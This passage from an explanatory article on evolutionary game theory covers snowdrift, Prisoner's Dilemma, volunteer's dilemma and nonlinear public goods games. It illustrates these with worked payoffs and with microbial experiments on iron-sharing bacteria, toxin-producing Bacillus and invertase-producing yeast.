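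Animals could avoid the waste if they had a way to settle who does the work. Doebeli and Hauert describe a strategy called Bourgeois, from the literature on animal fights, which defects when it holds the territory and cooperates when it does not. Drivers might similarly follow the rule that whoever is heading downhill shovels and whoever is heading uphill stays in the car. Exactly one driver in each pair then shovels. If each driver is equally likely to be going either way, the average payoff is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as if everyone cooperated. Among drivers who follow the rule, a driver who always shovels or never shovels would average only 1.5, so neither can invade. The mixture of cooperators and defectors is therefore stable only if individuals cannot use such a rule.

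### How a snowdrift becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma

Cooperators become rarer at equilibrium as the work becomes more costly. The next table keeps b at 3 and changes c.

| Cost c | Cooperators at equilibrium | Mean payoff at equilibrium | Mean payoff if all cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.40 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 2.5 | 29% | 0.86 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0% | 0 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |

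When c equals b, a lone shoveller gains nothing by shovelling, so S and P are both 0. Defect is already an ESS here by the second ESS condition, because T is still greater than R.

When c is between b and 2b, a lone shoveller is worse off than a driver who stays stuck, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With b = 3 and c = 4, two shovellers still get 1 each, but a lone one gets −1. Defectors do better than cooperators at every frequency, by 1 + x, where x is the frequency of cooperators. If c is more than 2b, the dilemma disappears because even shared shovelling is not worth the effort.

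Some versions of the game divide the benefit as well. In *Evolution of Cooperation*, each driver gets b/2 for getting home, so Always Defect becomes the only ESS when c exceeds b/2 rather than b. In either case, defection stops being an ESS when a cooperator that gets no help gains more from its own effort than the effort costs. A cooperator can produce a benefit larger than its cost and still fall short, because most of that benefit may go to others.

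### Is the snowdrift game common in nature?

Doebeli and Hauert argue that the snowdrift game, in which cooperators do better when defectors are common, may apply whenever a cooperative act produces something that others can exploit but that also benefits the cooperator. Yeast cells, for example, release an enzyme that breaks down sugar outside the cell, where other cells can take the products. Some bacteria release an enzyme that destroys penicillin. Hauert explains that a bacterium with enzyme-producing neighbours does best by making less of the enzyme and reproducing faster, but a bacterium without such neighbours needs its own protection.

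Larger animals may provide other examples. Meerkats take turns watching for predators while the rest of the group feeds. A sentinel that spots a predator gets a head start in reaching shelter, so guarding may be a meerkat's best choice if no other animal is on guard. Some lions and baboons put a lot of effort into hunting or defending territory, while others in the same group put in very little.

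These examples make the snowdrift game plausible in many species, but most of them rest on assumed payoffs. Meerkats are playing a snowdrift game only if a meerkat does better by guarding alone than by leaving the group unguarded, and better still by feeding while another guards. If a well-fed meerkat gains by guarding even when others are already on watch, defecting has no advantage. If a lone guard loses more than it gains, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and guarding needs some other explanation, such as benefits to relatives. We can't tell which of these is right just from seeing meerkats take turns. Similarly, lions might differ in effort because they differ in strength or hunger.

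Advocates of the snowdrift game acknowledge much of this. Doebeli and Hauert note that biologists still disagree, despite much research, about which game fish play when they leave the shoal to inspect a predator. In EvoLudo, his collection of online tutorials, Hauert warns that even the ranking of the payoffs is hard to establish in the field. He uses this difficulty to argue against relying on the Prisoner's Dilemma, which he says has "surprisingly little support" from biological evidence. The difficulty is a good reason not to assume a Prisoner's Dilemma by default, but it does not support the snowdrift game in particular.

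One solution is to infer the game from how the two types grow, and *Spatial Structure Facilitates Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, a study of bacteria, describes a way to do this. The growth rate of very rare cheats, relative to the cooperators around them, gives T − R. The growth rate of very rare cooperators, relative to the cheats around them, gives S − P. If both are positive, the two types should coexist. The method relies on fitness changing linearly with frequency, which may not hold over the whole range. It also doesn't compare R with P, so Turner and Chao needed a separate experiment to do that for phi6.

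### How one population can split into high and low investors

Cooperation is often a matter of degree. A bacterium can make a little enzyme or a lot, and a driver can shovel for five minutes or an hour. *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors* (Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback, 2004) studies a snowdrift game in which each individual can invest any amount up to a maximum. It finds that a population in which everyone invests the same amount can split into cooperators that invest heavily and defectors that invest very little.

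In this game, an individual that invests v, and whose partner invests u, gets

B(u + v) − C(v).

The benefit B depends on both investments together, and the cost C only on the individual's own. (In a continuous Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the benefit depends only on the partner's investment. An individual can then improve its payoff only by investing less, so investment declines to nothing.)

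Suppose everyone in a population invests u, and mutations change investment in small steps. A mutant that invests slightly more gains if its extra benefit exceeds its extra cost, so investment rises. If the extra cost is larger, investment falls. Investment may therefore settle at an intermediate level where the two are equal. Once the population reaches this level, investing the same amount can be either the best reply or the worst.

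Doebeli and Hauert give an example in which it is the worst. The benefit of a total investment z is 6z − 1.4z², the cost of investing v is 4.56v − 1.6v², and the maximum investment is 1. The population evolves towards an investment of 0.6. Once everyone invests that much, a mutant that invests v is ahead of the others by

0.2(v − 0.6)².

When everyone invests 0.6, a mutant that invests any other amount gets a higher payoff than the residents, so mutants that invest more and mutants that invest less can both invade. The residents get 3.024 each, while a mutant that invests nothing gets 3.096 and one that invests the maximum gets 3.056.

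Selection leads the population to an investment of 0.6, where every mutant does better than the common type. This happens because both curves level off, and the cost curve levels off more sharply. For an individual whose partner invests 0.6, each further unit of investment brings less benefit than the one before, but its cost falls even faster, so the individual does better by investing well above or well below 0.6. When the whole population increases its investment, the partner's contribution rises too. The benefit of a further unit then falls twice as fast, faster than its cost, so the general increase stops at 0.6.

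According to EvoLudo, with quadratic curves like these, the two groups move apart after the split until one invests the maximum and the other invests nothing. The payoffs between these two types are R = 3.44, S = 1.64, T = 4.60 and P = 0, which make an ordinary snowdrift game. At equilibrium, about 59 per cent are cooperators and everyone averages 2.69. That is less than the 3.02 everyone had before the split, and well below the 3.46 everyone could have had by investing 0.93. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback named this outcome the "Tragedy of the Commune". It is one possible explanation of how distinct cooperators and defectors arise, since the model starts with neither.

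The split depends on the shapes of the curves. With other quadratic curves, investment may rise to the maximum, fall to zero, go to either extreme depending on where it starts, or settle permanently at an intermediate level.

In *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, Sasaki and Okada (2015) showed that a population split into cooperators and defectors can also merge. In one of their simulations, half the population invested the maximum of 1 and half invested nothing, which is the stable mixture if those are the only two choices. They then allowed small mutations. The high investors evolved to invest less and the low investors to invest more, until everyone invested 0.5. The average payoff rose from 2.65 to 3.25, but merging can lower it in other cases.

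In the merged population, a mutant that invests v now does worse than the others by 0.7(v − 0.5)², so neither a complete defector nor a full cooperator can invade. Moderate cooperation is an ESS here, but complete defection and full cooperation are not.

Sasaki and Okada found that merging occurs over a wider range of payoffs than splitting. Only merging can occur if each further unit of investment costs more than the last, because two moderate investors then produce the same total at a lower combined cost than one full investor and one defector. How often either happens in nature depends on the curvature of real costs and benefits, which is even harder to measure than the four payoffs of the simple game.

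## How does the shape of a shared benefit decide whether cheats lose their advantage?

Many cooperative acts, such as a meerkat's guard duty or a yeast cell's release of an enzyme, benefit a whole group and not just one partner. Such a benefit is called a public good. Some members spend time or energy to produce it, and all members can use it. Whether cheats do well depends on how the benefit grows as more members contribute.

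Suppose that individuals form groups of N at random. Let B(k) be the benefit that each member gets when k members contribute, and let c be the cost to each contributor. An individual whose N − 1 companions include j cooperators gets B(j + 1) − c if it contributes and B(j) if it does not. Contributing therefore pays if

B(j + 1) − B(j) > c.

In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors have the same companions on average. The cooperators' payoff advantage is therefore the average over all groups of B(j + 1) − B(j), the benefit a cooperator gets from its own contribution when j companions also cooperate, minus the cost c. When cooperators are very rare, almost nobody has a cooperator among its companions, so this advantage is close to B(1) − B(0) − c. Defect is an ESS if B(1) − B(0) is less than c, meaning that a lone contributor gains less from its contribution than the contribution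 costs. The benefits added by later contributions determine what happens once cooperators are more common.

### When each contribution adds the same amount

In the usual model of a public good, each cooperator puts c into a common pool, the pool grows by a factor r, and all N members share it equally. Every contribution adds rc/N to each member's payoff, however many others contribute, so defectors lead by

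c − rc/N

at every frequency. Take groups of five with r = 3 and c = 1. Defectors lead by 0.4 whether cooperators make up 90 per cent of the population or 10 per cent, although everyone would get 2 if all cooperated and nothing if all defected. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, show that Defect is the only ESS if r is less than N, and Cooperate if r is greater. The two types cannot coexist in this linear game, and the starting mix cannot affect which of them wins, as Hauert (2006) notes in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*.

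Within any mixed group, defectors lead by the full contribution of 1, because everyone shares the same pool but only cooperators contributed to it. Their average lead across groups is smaller because a cooperator's group always has at least one contributor, the cooperator itself. If r were 6, each contribution would return 1.2 to the contributor, so cooperators would average 0.2 more than defectors, even though defectors would still be ahead by 1 in every mixed group.

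Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of a population reverses in the whole. The paradox disappears if the whole population forms a single group. Defectors then spread however large r is, even if each would get a higher payoff by contributing, because a contribution raises everyone else's payoff by more than it raises the contributor's.

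### Bacteria that share iron

Experiments on microbes often find that cheats gain less as they become more common, which the linear game does not predict. Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues tried to explain this in *Frequency Dependence and Cooperation* (2007). They began from the usual theoretical result that, if cooperators and cheats differ only slightly, their losses from a shortage of cooperators cancel out. William Hamilton had found a similar result for cooperation between relatives in 1964.

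The losses may not cancel if the types differ a lot. One possible reason is that cooperators get more than an average share of the public good, because they live near other cooperators or keep some of what they make. Another is that populations with more cooperators grow for longer, which gives cheats more time to benefit from growing faster.

Cheats gain less when they are common because a shortage of cooperators ends growth sooner. Suppose that cooperators grow at a rate of 1 and cheats at a rate of 1 + s for a time T. The ratio of cheats to cooperators then increases by a factor of e^(sT). With s = 0.2, the factor is 7.4 if growth lasts for 10 units of time and 2.7 if a shortage of cooperators ends it after 5. The factor is above 1 for any positive s and T, so this kind of frequency dependence slows the spread of cheats but never gives cooperators the advantage.

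Ross-Gillespie and colleagues tested this explanation on *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects human lungs. Its cells release siderophores, molecules that capture scarce iron, which other cells can take up. The researchers used three pairs of strains, each with a cooperator that made the main siderophore and a cheat that did not. One cheat came from exposure to ultraviolet light, one from a gene deletion and one from a spontaneous mutation. The starting mixtures ranged from one cheat per 1,000 cooperators to 100 cheats per cooperator, and constant shaking kept the cells from clustering.

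In all three pairs, cheats that started out common had lower relative fitness after 24 hours than cheats that started out rare. The cultures that began with the most cheats also reached only about a tenth of the density of those that began with the fewest. In a further experiment with one pair, the researchers stopped some cultures after six hours and found little sign in them that the cheats' success depended on frequency. These results support the idea that cheats need time and growth to exploit cooperators.

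These results do not show that cooperators would persist. In two of the three pairs, cheats were at least as fit as cooperators even when cheats were common, as in the phi6 virus. Ross-Gillespie and colleagues expected such cheats to take over eventually if groups did not compete, and they noted that doctors routinely find strains without siderophores in patients with late-stage cystic fibrosis. In the third pair, cheats did worse than cooperators when cheats were common. The growth model cannot explain that reversal, so these cooperators must have had some other advantage, such as keeping part of the iron for themselves.

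### When one volunteer is enough

In the volunteer's dilemma, a single contribution provides the whole benefit. Every member of the group gets b if anyone contributes, and further contributions add nothing. A cooperator always gets b − c, while a defector gets b unless all of its companions defect too. The average payoffs are

W(C) = b − c

W(D) = b[1 − (1 − x)^(N−1)],

and they are equal when

(1 − x)^(N−1) = c/b.

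The left-hand side is the chance that none of an individual's companions volunteers. If that chance is higher than c/b, cooperators do better and become more common, which lowers the chance. If it is lower, defectors do better. The equilibrium is therefore stable, and neither pure strategy is an ESS as long as b is greater than c. With two players this is much like the snowdrift game, except that two cooperators each bear the full cost.

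The next table shows the equilibrium when c/b = 0.2.

| Group size | Cooperators at equilibrium | Average number of volunteers per group | Chance that nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 1.7 | 13% |
| 20 | 8% | 1.6 | 18% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 20% |

Each member of a larger group has more companions to rely on, so each is less likely to volunteer. The average number of volunteers hardly changes, but the chance of having none rises towards c/b. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* concludes that the benefit to the group falls as the group grows, and *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (2009) finds that the problem remains even if the members are close relatives. According to Archetti and Scheuring, the share of cooperators still falls roughly in proportion to 1/N if volunteers split the cost.

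The average payoff does not fall, however, because volunteers always get b − c and defectors average the same at equilibrium. Larger groups fail more often, but a smaller fraction of their members volunteer.

### When several contributors are needed

Now suppose that groups of five get the benefit only if at least three members contribute. Game theorists call this a threshold game. An individual's contribution makes a difference only if exactly two of its four companions contribute, which happens with probability 6x²(1 − x)². The cooperators' lead is therefore

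6x²(1 − x)²b − c.

If b = 5 and c = 1, cooperators' average payoff is 0.76 lower than defectors' when cooperators make up 10 per cent of the population, because their groups usually have too few contributors. It is 0.88 higher at 50 per cent. At 90 per cent it is again 0.76 lower, because their groups usually have enough contributors without them.

The two types do equally well when 6x²(1 − x)² = 0.2, at x = 0.24 and x = 0.76. Cooperators die out if they start below 24 per cent of the population. From any higher share, they move to 76 per cent and stay there. So both a population of defectors and this mixture are stable.

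A few defectors among cooperators would spread until they made up 24 per cent of the population, then stop. In a game between pairs, this would mean that defection is not an ESS, but here a small number of cooperators still cannot invade a population of only defectors.

The maximum of 6x²(1 − x)² is 0.375. If c/b exceeds this, defectors do better at every frequency. As c/b rises towards this limit, the share of cooperators in the stable mixture falls from 76 to 50 per cent, and just past the limit cooperation disappears. Lowering the cost again does not restore it, because a rare cooperator still bears a cost and gets no benefit.

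The outcome changes with the number of contributors that the group needs. The next table keeps groups of five and c/b = 0.2.

| Contributors needed | Cooperators die out if they start below | Otherwise they settle at | Chance of success there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 33% | 87% |
| 2 | 6% | 55% | 87% |
| 3 | 24% | 76% | 91% |
| 4 | 45% | 94% | 97% |
| 5 | 67% | 100% | 100% |

When a group needs more contributors, cooperation is harder to start but more common once established. Defection is an ESS in every row except the first. In the last row, cooperation is also an ESS because every member is indispensable. Peña and colleagues (2024) report that larger groups have a lower share of volunteers and a lower chance of success, both when one volunteer is enough and in threshold games that require more.

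### A toxin that bacteria share

A real benefit may rise steeply around a threshold without jumping all at once. Patel, Raymond and colleagues describe a likely example in *Crystal toxins and the volunteer's dilemma in bacteria* (2019). *Bacillus thuringiensis* infects insects that swallow its spores. To get from the gut into the rest of the body, the bacteria need enough toxin to make holes in the gut wall. The toxin can form up to 35 per cent of a cell's dry mass. Cheats that do not make the toxin produce about 30 per cent more spores on average, and they can enter through holes made by other cells' toxin.

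In the model, an insect swallows a random group of spores, and the chance of infection depends on the group's total toxin, t, along an S-shaped curve:

chance of infection = 1/(1 + e^(2−t)).

A bacterium's fitness is this chance multiplied by its growth once inside. In Patel and colleagues' numerical example, each cooperator makes 0.17 units of toxin and grows 11 per cent less as a result.

With these numbers, a cheat whose companions are all cheats is about 3 per cent less fit than a cooperator with the same companions. Rare cooperators can therefore invade, and defection is not an ESS. Whether cheats can invade cooperators depends on how many spores the insect swallows. In a group of five, a cheat among cooperators is 1 per cent less fit than they are, so cooperators take over. A cheat is 2 per cent fitter in a group of 10 and 12 per cent fitter in a group of 30, because the others probably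 make enough toxin without it. In these larger groups the two types coexist.

This result depends on the curve rising slightly at its low end. In the model, a group that makes no toxin still has a 12 per cent chance of infection, and one cooperator raises that chance to 14 per cent. If a lone cooperator made no difference, defection would be an ESS, as it is in the game that needs three contributors.

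Field evidence fits the model reasonably well. Toxin producers and non-producers live together in natural populations, and experiments have found that cheats do better when they are rarer and when bacteria are denser. Patel and colleagues say experiments could also test the model's more surprising prediction, that a moderate tendency for each type to cluster can help cheats in large groups. Some groups then have more toxin than they need, so additional cooperators there bear the burden of producing it for very little benefit.

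Ross-Gillespie and colleagues found no frequency dependence in their simplest model. Patel and colleagues attribute their different result to the curved benefit and to the large gap between making toxin and making none. Group size also matters, because a cell in a small group can noticeably raise its own chance of infecting the insect. In the earlier model, all cells draw on one pool so large that a cell's own contribution makes no difference to what it gets.

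### Synergy and discounting

Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, link several of these games with a single number, w. Let b again be what each member gains from the first contribution. The second adds wb, the third w²b, and so on. If w is less than 1, the benefit levels off, which they call discounting. If w is greater than 1, each contribution adds more than the last, which they call synergy. The linear game has w = 1 and the volunteer's dilemma has w = 0.

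An individual's contribution adds b if none of its companions cooperates, and each cooperating companion multiplies that amount by w. A random companion multiplies it by 1 − x + wx on average, so the cooperators' lead is

b(1 − x + wx)^(N−1) − c.

Setting this to zero gives the equilibrium,

x* = [1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1))]/(1 − w),

if the result is between 0 and 1. The four outcomes of pairwise games all reappear, as the next table shows for groups of five with c = 1.

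| b | w | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | Defectors take over |
| 2 | 0.5 | The types coexist, with 32% cooperators |
| 2 | 0.9 | Cooperators take over |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | Cooperators take over if they start above 11%, and otherwise die out |

The first two rows have the same discounting but different results. Discounting shrinks the cheats' lead as they become common, but they fall behind cooperators only if a contributor gains more from the first contribution than it gives up to make it. Synergy instead helps cooperators most when they are already common, so it can protect an established population of cooperators but cannot help a lone cooperator among defectors.

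Archetti and Scheuring trace the general rule to a 1991 paper by Uzi Motro. If the benefit levels off, either one type takes over or the two coexist stably. If it accelerates, one type takes over, and the starting mix may decide which. The threshold game can have both a stable mixture and a stable population of defectors because its benefit first accelerates and then levels off. Hauert and colleagues point out that with an arbitrary benefit curve, there can be up to N − 1 mixtures at which the types do equally well.

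Group size also matters here, because members often divide a fixed benefit. Suppose the first contribution is worth 10 in total, w = 0.5 and c = 1. Cooperators take over in pairs, settle at 32 per cent in groups of five and 3 per cent in groups of nine, and disappear in groups of 10 or more. As groups grow, the same cooperative act goes from being favoured to being part of a snowdrift game and then a Prisoner's Dilemma.

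Archetti and Scheuring argue that biologists have paid too much attention to the linear game. They know of no linear public goods outside artificial experiments on behaviour, whereas the benefits of enzymes usually level off or follow an S-shaped curve. This is a strong reason to doubt that the cheats' lead is constant in nature, but a weaker reason to expect coexistence, which also requires that a lone producer gain at least as much as it loses by producing.

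### Mixed games and changing returns

More recent models combine different kinds of benefit. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments*, suppose that each group plays a discounting game with some probability and a synergistic game otherwise, in an infinite well-mixed population. They find a fifth outcome, in which full cooperation and a mixture are both stable. For example, take groups of five with b = 1.2 and c = 1, and let w be 0.1 in 80 per cent of groups and 1.9 in the rest. Cooperators then settle at 10 per cent if they start below 41 per cent and take over if they start above it. Rare cooperators can invade defectors, so defection is not an ESS, but cooperators that start out rare remain a small minority. (If the mix of games itself responds to the number of cooperators, the population may cycle.)

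*Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) finds the same five outcomes in well-mixed populations that play a mixture of two-player and three-player games. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) places the groups on a regular network. When returns are nonlinear and players mix at random, there is a range of benefit-to-cost ratios in which neither defection nor cooperation clearly succeeds. On the network, a single threshold within that range separates success for defection from success for cooperation.

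Another approach lets the multiplier of the common pool change with the number of contributors. In Hauert and McAvoy's version, it moves in a straight line from r₁ with one contributor to r_N when all N contribute. The types do equally well at

x* = (N − r₁)/(2(r_N − r₁)).

Suppose individuals interact in groups of five, where cooperators' contributions are multiplied and shared equally among all members. If the multiplier falls steadily from 7 with one cooperator to 4 with five, defection is not an evolutionarily stable strategy, and the population settles at one third cooperators. If the multiplier instead rises steadily from 3 to 7, defection is evolutionarily stable, and cooperators take over only if they start above a quarter of the population.

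Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*. They show that which type is more common in the long run depends only on the multiplier when everyone in a group contributes. In a population of 100 with groups of five, cooperators are more common if that multiplier is above about 5.2. By this measure, defectors do better in the first example even though defection is not an ESS there, and cooperators do better in the second even though defection is an ESS.

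The difference arises because Wang and colleagues assume a finite population with very weak selection and very rare mutations. Each new type then dies out or takes over, largely by chance, before another mutant appears, so the population spends almost all its time with only one type. A type that takes over passes through every frequency on the way, so its success depends on its average advantage across all of them. In that average, the gains from the first contribution, the second and so on have equal weight, and they add up to the benefit of full contribution. By contrast, whether defection is an ESS depends only on the gain from the first contribution.

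## What have experiments with microbes shown?

Experiments with microbes have found cases in which defection is not evolutionarily stable, even in well-mixed populations. In some cultures of baker's yeast, cooperators and cheats each increase in frequency when rare. Other strains and growth conditions give different results, and many experiments can't show whether defection is stable because they never start with cooperators rare.

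### Why each type must start out rare

Whether defection is an ESS depends on what happens to a few cooperators in a population of cheats. A competition that starts only with equal numbers of the two types cannot distinguish a snowdrift game from a Prisoner's Dilemma. The earlier examples were a Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1 and a snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2.5. When half the population cheats, cheats have a higher average payoff than cooperators, by 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and by 0.375 in the snowdrift game, so they increase in both. Cooperators eventually die out in the Prisoner's Dilemma but settle at 29 per cent of the population in the snowdrift game.

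In *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, Raj and Saini (2024) began by mixing equal numbers of cooperating and cheating yeast in six cultures. A day later, about 70 per cent of the cells were cheats. This result alone does not show whether the cooperators would have died out or persisted as a stable minority.

Starting experiments from several different mixtures is better, but an advantage that shrinks as cheats spread does not settle the matter, as experiments with the virus phi6 showed. It is not even good evidence of cheating. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* bacteria cheat when they lack LasR, a protein that switches on the release of shared enzymes. *Inactivation of MexT in Pseudomonas aeruginosa PAO1 destabilizes cooperation* (2026) describes their shrinking advantage as a feature of social cheating. But *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*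 (Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues, 2025), which was not about cooperation, reports the same pattern.

Ascensao's team used *Escherichia coli* strains with one or two of five beneficial mutations, all from the early generations of a long-running evolution experiment. In that experiment, the bacteria live on glucose, and researchers move a hundredth of each population to fresh medium every day. The team made pairs of strains compete from starting shares of about 1, 20, 80 and 99 per cent. In about 80 per cent of the pairs, a strain's advantage depended on its frequency, and it usually shrank as the strain became more common. The advantage clearly changed sign in only two pairs.

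Much of the effect arises because a faster-growing mutant has less time to build up its lead when it is common. If the mutant grows 10 per cent faster than its ancestor, a population of mutants uses up the glucose about 9 per cent sooner than a population of ancestors, which leaves 9 per cent less time for growth each day. Biologists should therefore expect some negative frequency dependence between almost any two strains that grow at different rates on a limited food supply, whether or not either cooperates. As with the iron-sharing bacteria of the previous section, a shorter growth period shrinks the lead without reversing it, so the two pairs that changed sign must have interacted in some other way.

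### Yeast that share sugar

Yeast cells grow better on glucose and fructose than on sucrose, which they can split into those two sugars with an enzyme called invertase. The enzyme works just outside the cell's membrane, so most of the glucose and fructose drifts away to other cells. Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden found in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast* (2009) that a cell keeps about 1 per cent of the glucose and fructose it produces this way.

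Researchers grew ordinary yeast cells, which cooperate by making invertase, in well-mixed cultures with cheats that lacked the gene for it. Both cooperators and cheats increased when they started out rare, so neither cooperation nor defection was an evolutionarily stable strategy. When the researchers did not add to the disadvantage of cooperating, cooperators settled at about 30 per cent of the population.

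The 1 per cent that cooperators keep cannot explain this by itself. Let k be the share of the sugar that a cooperator keeps, and measure sugar so that each cell in a population of only cooperators gets 1 unit. If growth rose in proportion to sugar, the payoffs would be

W(C) = k + (1 − k)x − c

W(D) = (1 − k)x.

Cooperators would have an advantage of k − c at every frequency. They would take over if k were greater than c and die out if k were smaller, as with any linear public good.

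In fact, yeast grows much faster with a trace of sugar than with none, and further sugar adds less and less. Gore and colleagues represented this by raising the amount of sugar to the power 0.15:

W(C) = [k + (1 − k)x]^0.15 − c

W(D) = [(1 − k)x]^0.15.

If k = 0.01, a lone cooperator among cheats gets 0.01^0.15 − c, or 0.50 − c, while the cheats get nothing. Keeping a hundredth of the sugar brings half of the full benefit. A lone cheat among cooperators gets 0.99^0.15, or 0.9985, while the cooperators get 1 − c each. Each type can therefore invade the other when c is between 0.0015 and 0.50. A cooperator keeps the same amount of sugar in both cases, but that sugar brings over 300 times as much benefit when the cell has no other source.

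The next table shows what the formula gives for different costs.

| Cost c | Cooperators at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% |
| 0.002 | 72% |
| 0.004 | 31% |
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.04 | 2% |
| 0.5 | almost 0% |
| More than 0.5012 | 0% |

A fitness reduction of about 0.004 gives roughly the mixture that Gore and colleagues observed. This figure is plausible because Koschwanez, Foster and Murray (2011), in *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast*, measured a reduction of 0.35 per cent in cells that they forced to make invertase.

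Gore's team could also lower the cooperators' share by limiting the supply of histidine, an amino acid that every cell needs. The cooperators could not make their own, so the shortage slowed their growth and raised the effective cost of cooperation. Adding glucose to the medium also lowered their share, and when conditions were unfavourable enough for cooperators, cheats took over.

In the formula, added glucose has this effect because it replaces sugar that cooperators would otherwise supply. With a cost of 0.004, cooperators increase until the shared sugar reaches 31 per cent of what a population of only cooperators would provide. If the experimenter supplies a third of this 31 per cent as glucose, cooperators settle at about 21 per cent of the population. If the experimenter supplies all of it, defection is an ESS, because even a lone cooperator gains too little from its own invertase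 to cover the cost.

Ordinary yeast also adjusts its invertase production to its surroundings. Raj and Saini explain that a little glucose raises the invertase gene's activity to eight times its basal level, while a lot of glucose shuts the gene down. A cell therefore tends to cheat when its neighbours produce invertase and to cooperate when they cheat. This behaviour, the "facultative cheating" in the title of the 2009 paper, is the best reply in a snowdrift game.

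### Cheats that can feed themselves

The cheats in these cultures could barely grow on sucrose without cooperators. In *Experimental evolution of yeast shows that public-goods upregulation can evolve*, Lindsay, Holder and colleagues (2024) made a stronger cheat by deleting the invertase gene from a different strain of the same species. This strain can also take in sucrose whole and digest it inside the cell, so the new cheats could grow alone, though more slowly than cooperators.

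The researchers started well-shaken cultures with cooperators at seven frequencies, from 0.9 to 90 per cent. Cheats did better in all of them over a day's growth, and their lead did not change significantly with frequency. This looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a population of cooperators grows faster than a population of cheats, but cooperators cannot invade the cheats. The formula for the earlier yeast suggests that this happens because a cell that already has some sugar gains less from the extra 1 per cent, as it does when an experimenter adds glucose.

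The outcome changed when the populations had time to evolve. Lindsay and colleagues started three cultures with about 10 per cent cooperators and transferred them to fresh medium ten times over about 100 generations. The cooperators' share fell to about 6 per cent and then levelled off. Cooperators from the end of the experiment were not outcompeted by the original cheats, and they made more invertase than their ancestors.

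This is surprising, because making more of a public good usually costs more and gives cheats more to exploit. To check that the extra invertase was responsible, the researchers gave the original cooperators an additional, highly active copy of the gene. These cooperators did about as well as the cheats, and for another 100 generations they resisted cheats that started at 10 per cent of the population. The extra sugar made cooperators produce more of the transporters that bring sugar into the cell, and made their competitors use sugar less efficiently.

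Defection can stop being stable because cooperators evolve, as happened in the later experiments with phi6. But cheats need not have caused the change, since cooperators that Lindsay and colleagues grew without cheats also evolved to make more invertase.

### Cooperators that keep more for themselves

Raj and Saini continued their six cultures for about 200 generations, transferring a hundredth of each to fresh sucrose every day. Cooperators rose from about 30 per cent after the first day to about 70 per cent at the end. To find out which type had changed, the researchers competed each evolved type against the original version of the other, again starting from equal numbers. Evolved cheats did no better than the original ones, but evolved cooperators made up about half the population after a day, instead of 30 per cent.

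The evolved cooperators grew no faster by themselves. But all six lines had extra copies of DNA regions that contain sugar transporter genes, and three also had an extra copy of the region containing the invertase gene. Raj and Saini propose that more transporters let a cell capture more of the sugar it releases before the sugar drifts away. Biologists call this privatization because it turns part of a public good into a private one.

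Gore's formula implies that cooperators could become much more common by keeping slightly more of the sugar for themselves. For example, at one fixed cost of cooperation, raising the share they keep from 1 to 2 per cent raises their equilibrium frequency from 30 to 69 per cent.

This explanation is likely but not certain, because Raj and Saini did not measure how much sugar the evolved cells kept. Exploitation by cheats was not necessary for the change, since cooperators that evolved alone in sucrose improved by about as much. The 70 per cent share may not be an equilibrium, because the researchers did not start the evolved types at very low or very high shares. The cooperators could still have been increasing, or cheats could later have evolved a response.

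### When a population grows best with some cheats

Most models of cooperation imply that cheats reduce what a group can produce. *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues, 2010) reports an exception in yeast. Cheats, which don't make the enzyme invertase, were 4 per cent fitter than cooperators when the only food was glucose, which yeast can use without it. On plates of sucrose, where invertase is useful, a population of cooperators grew about 20 per cent faster than a population of cheats. When the researchers grew mixtures on similar plates until the sugar ran out, the largest final populations contained both types.

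This can happen even in a simple game between pairs if S and T average more than R, as they do in Turner and Chao's estimates for phi6. In the simple snowdrift game, S and T average exactly R, so even a small departure from its assumptions could make a few cheats beneficial.

Yeast populations that include some cheats have an advantage because populations of only cooperators waste resources. A population of only cooperators quickly turns its sucrose into a burst of glucose. Yeast grows fast when glucose is abundant, but it produces fewer cells from each unit of sugar. With some cheats present, the glucose appears more slowly and lasts longer. Cooperators also keep making invertase after the sucrose has run out, because they respond to the level of glucose rather than sucrose.

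MacLean and colleagues built a detailed model of this process and found that a mixture grew best only if three conditions held:

- Cells use sugar less efficiently when it is abundant.
- Invertase is costly, and cells do not match its production to the amount of sucrose.
- Cooperators and cheats are not perfectly mixed.

In the model, removing any one of these made a population of only cooperators the most productive. Experiments supported two of the three predictions. The benefit of having cheats disappeared at a very low concentration of sucrose, where cells waste little sugar, and the researchers could not detect it in well-shaken flasks. They could not easily test what would happen if cells matched their invertase to the sucrose, so only the model supports the third prediction.

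Researchers therefore need to measure whether cheats lower group output, as is usually claimed, rather than treat it as part of the definition of cheating. MacLean and colleagues question the terms themselves, writing that if adding more producers makes everyone worse off, "it is hard to see invertase production as cooperation".

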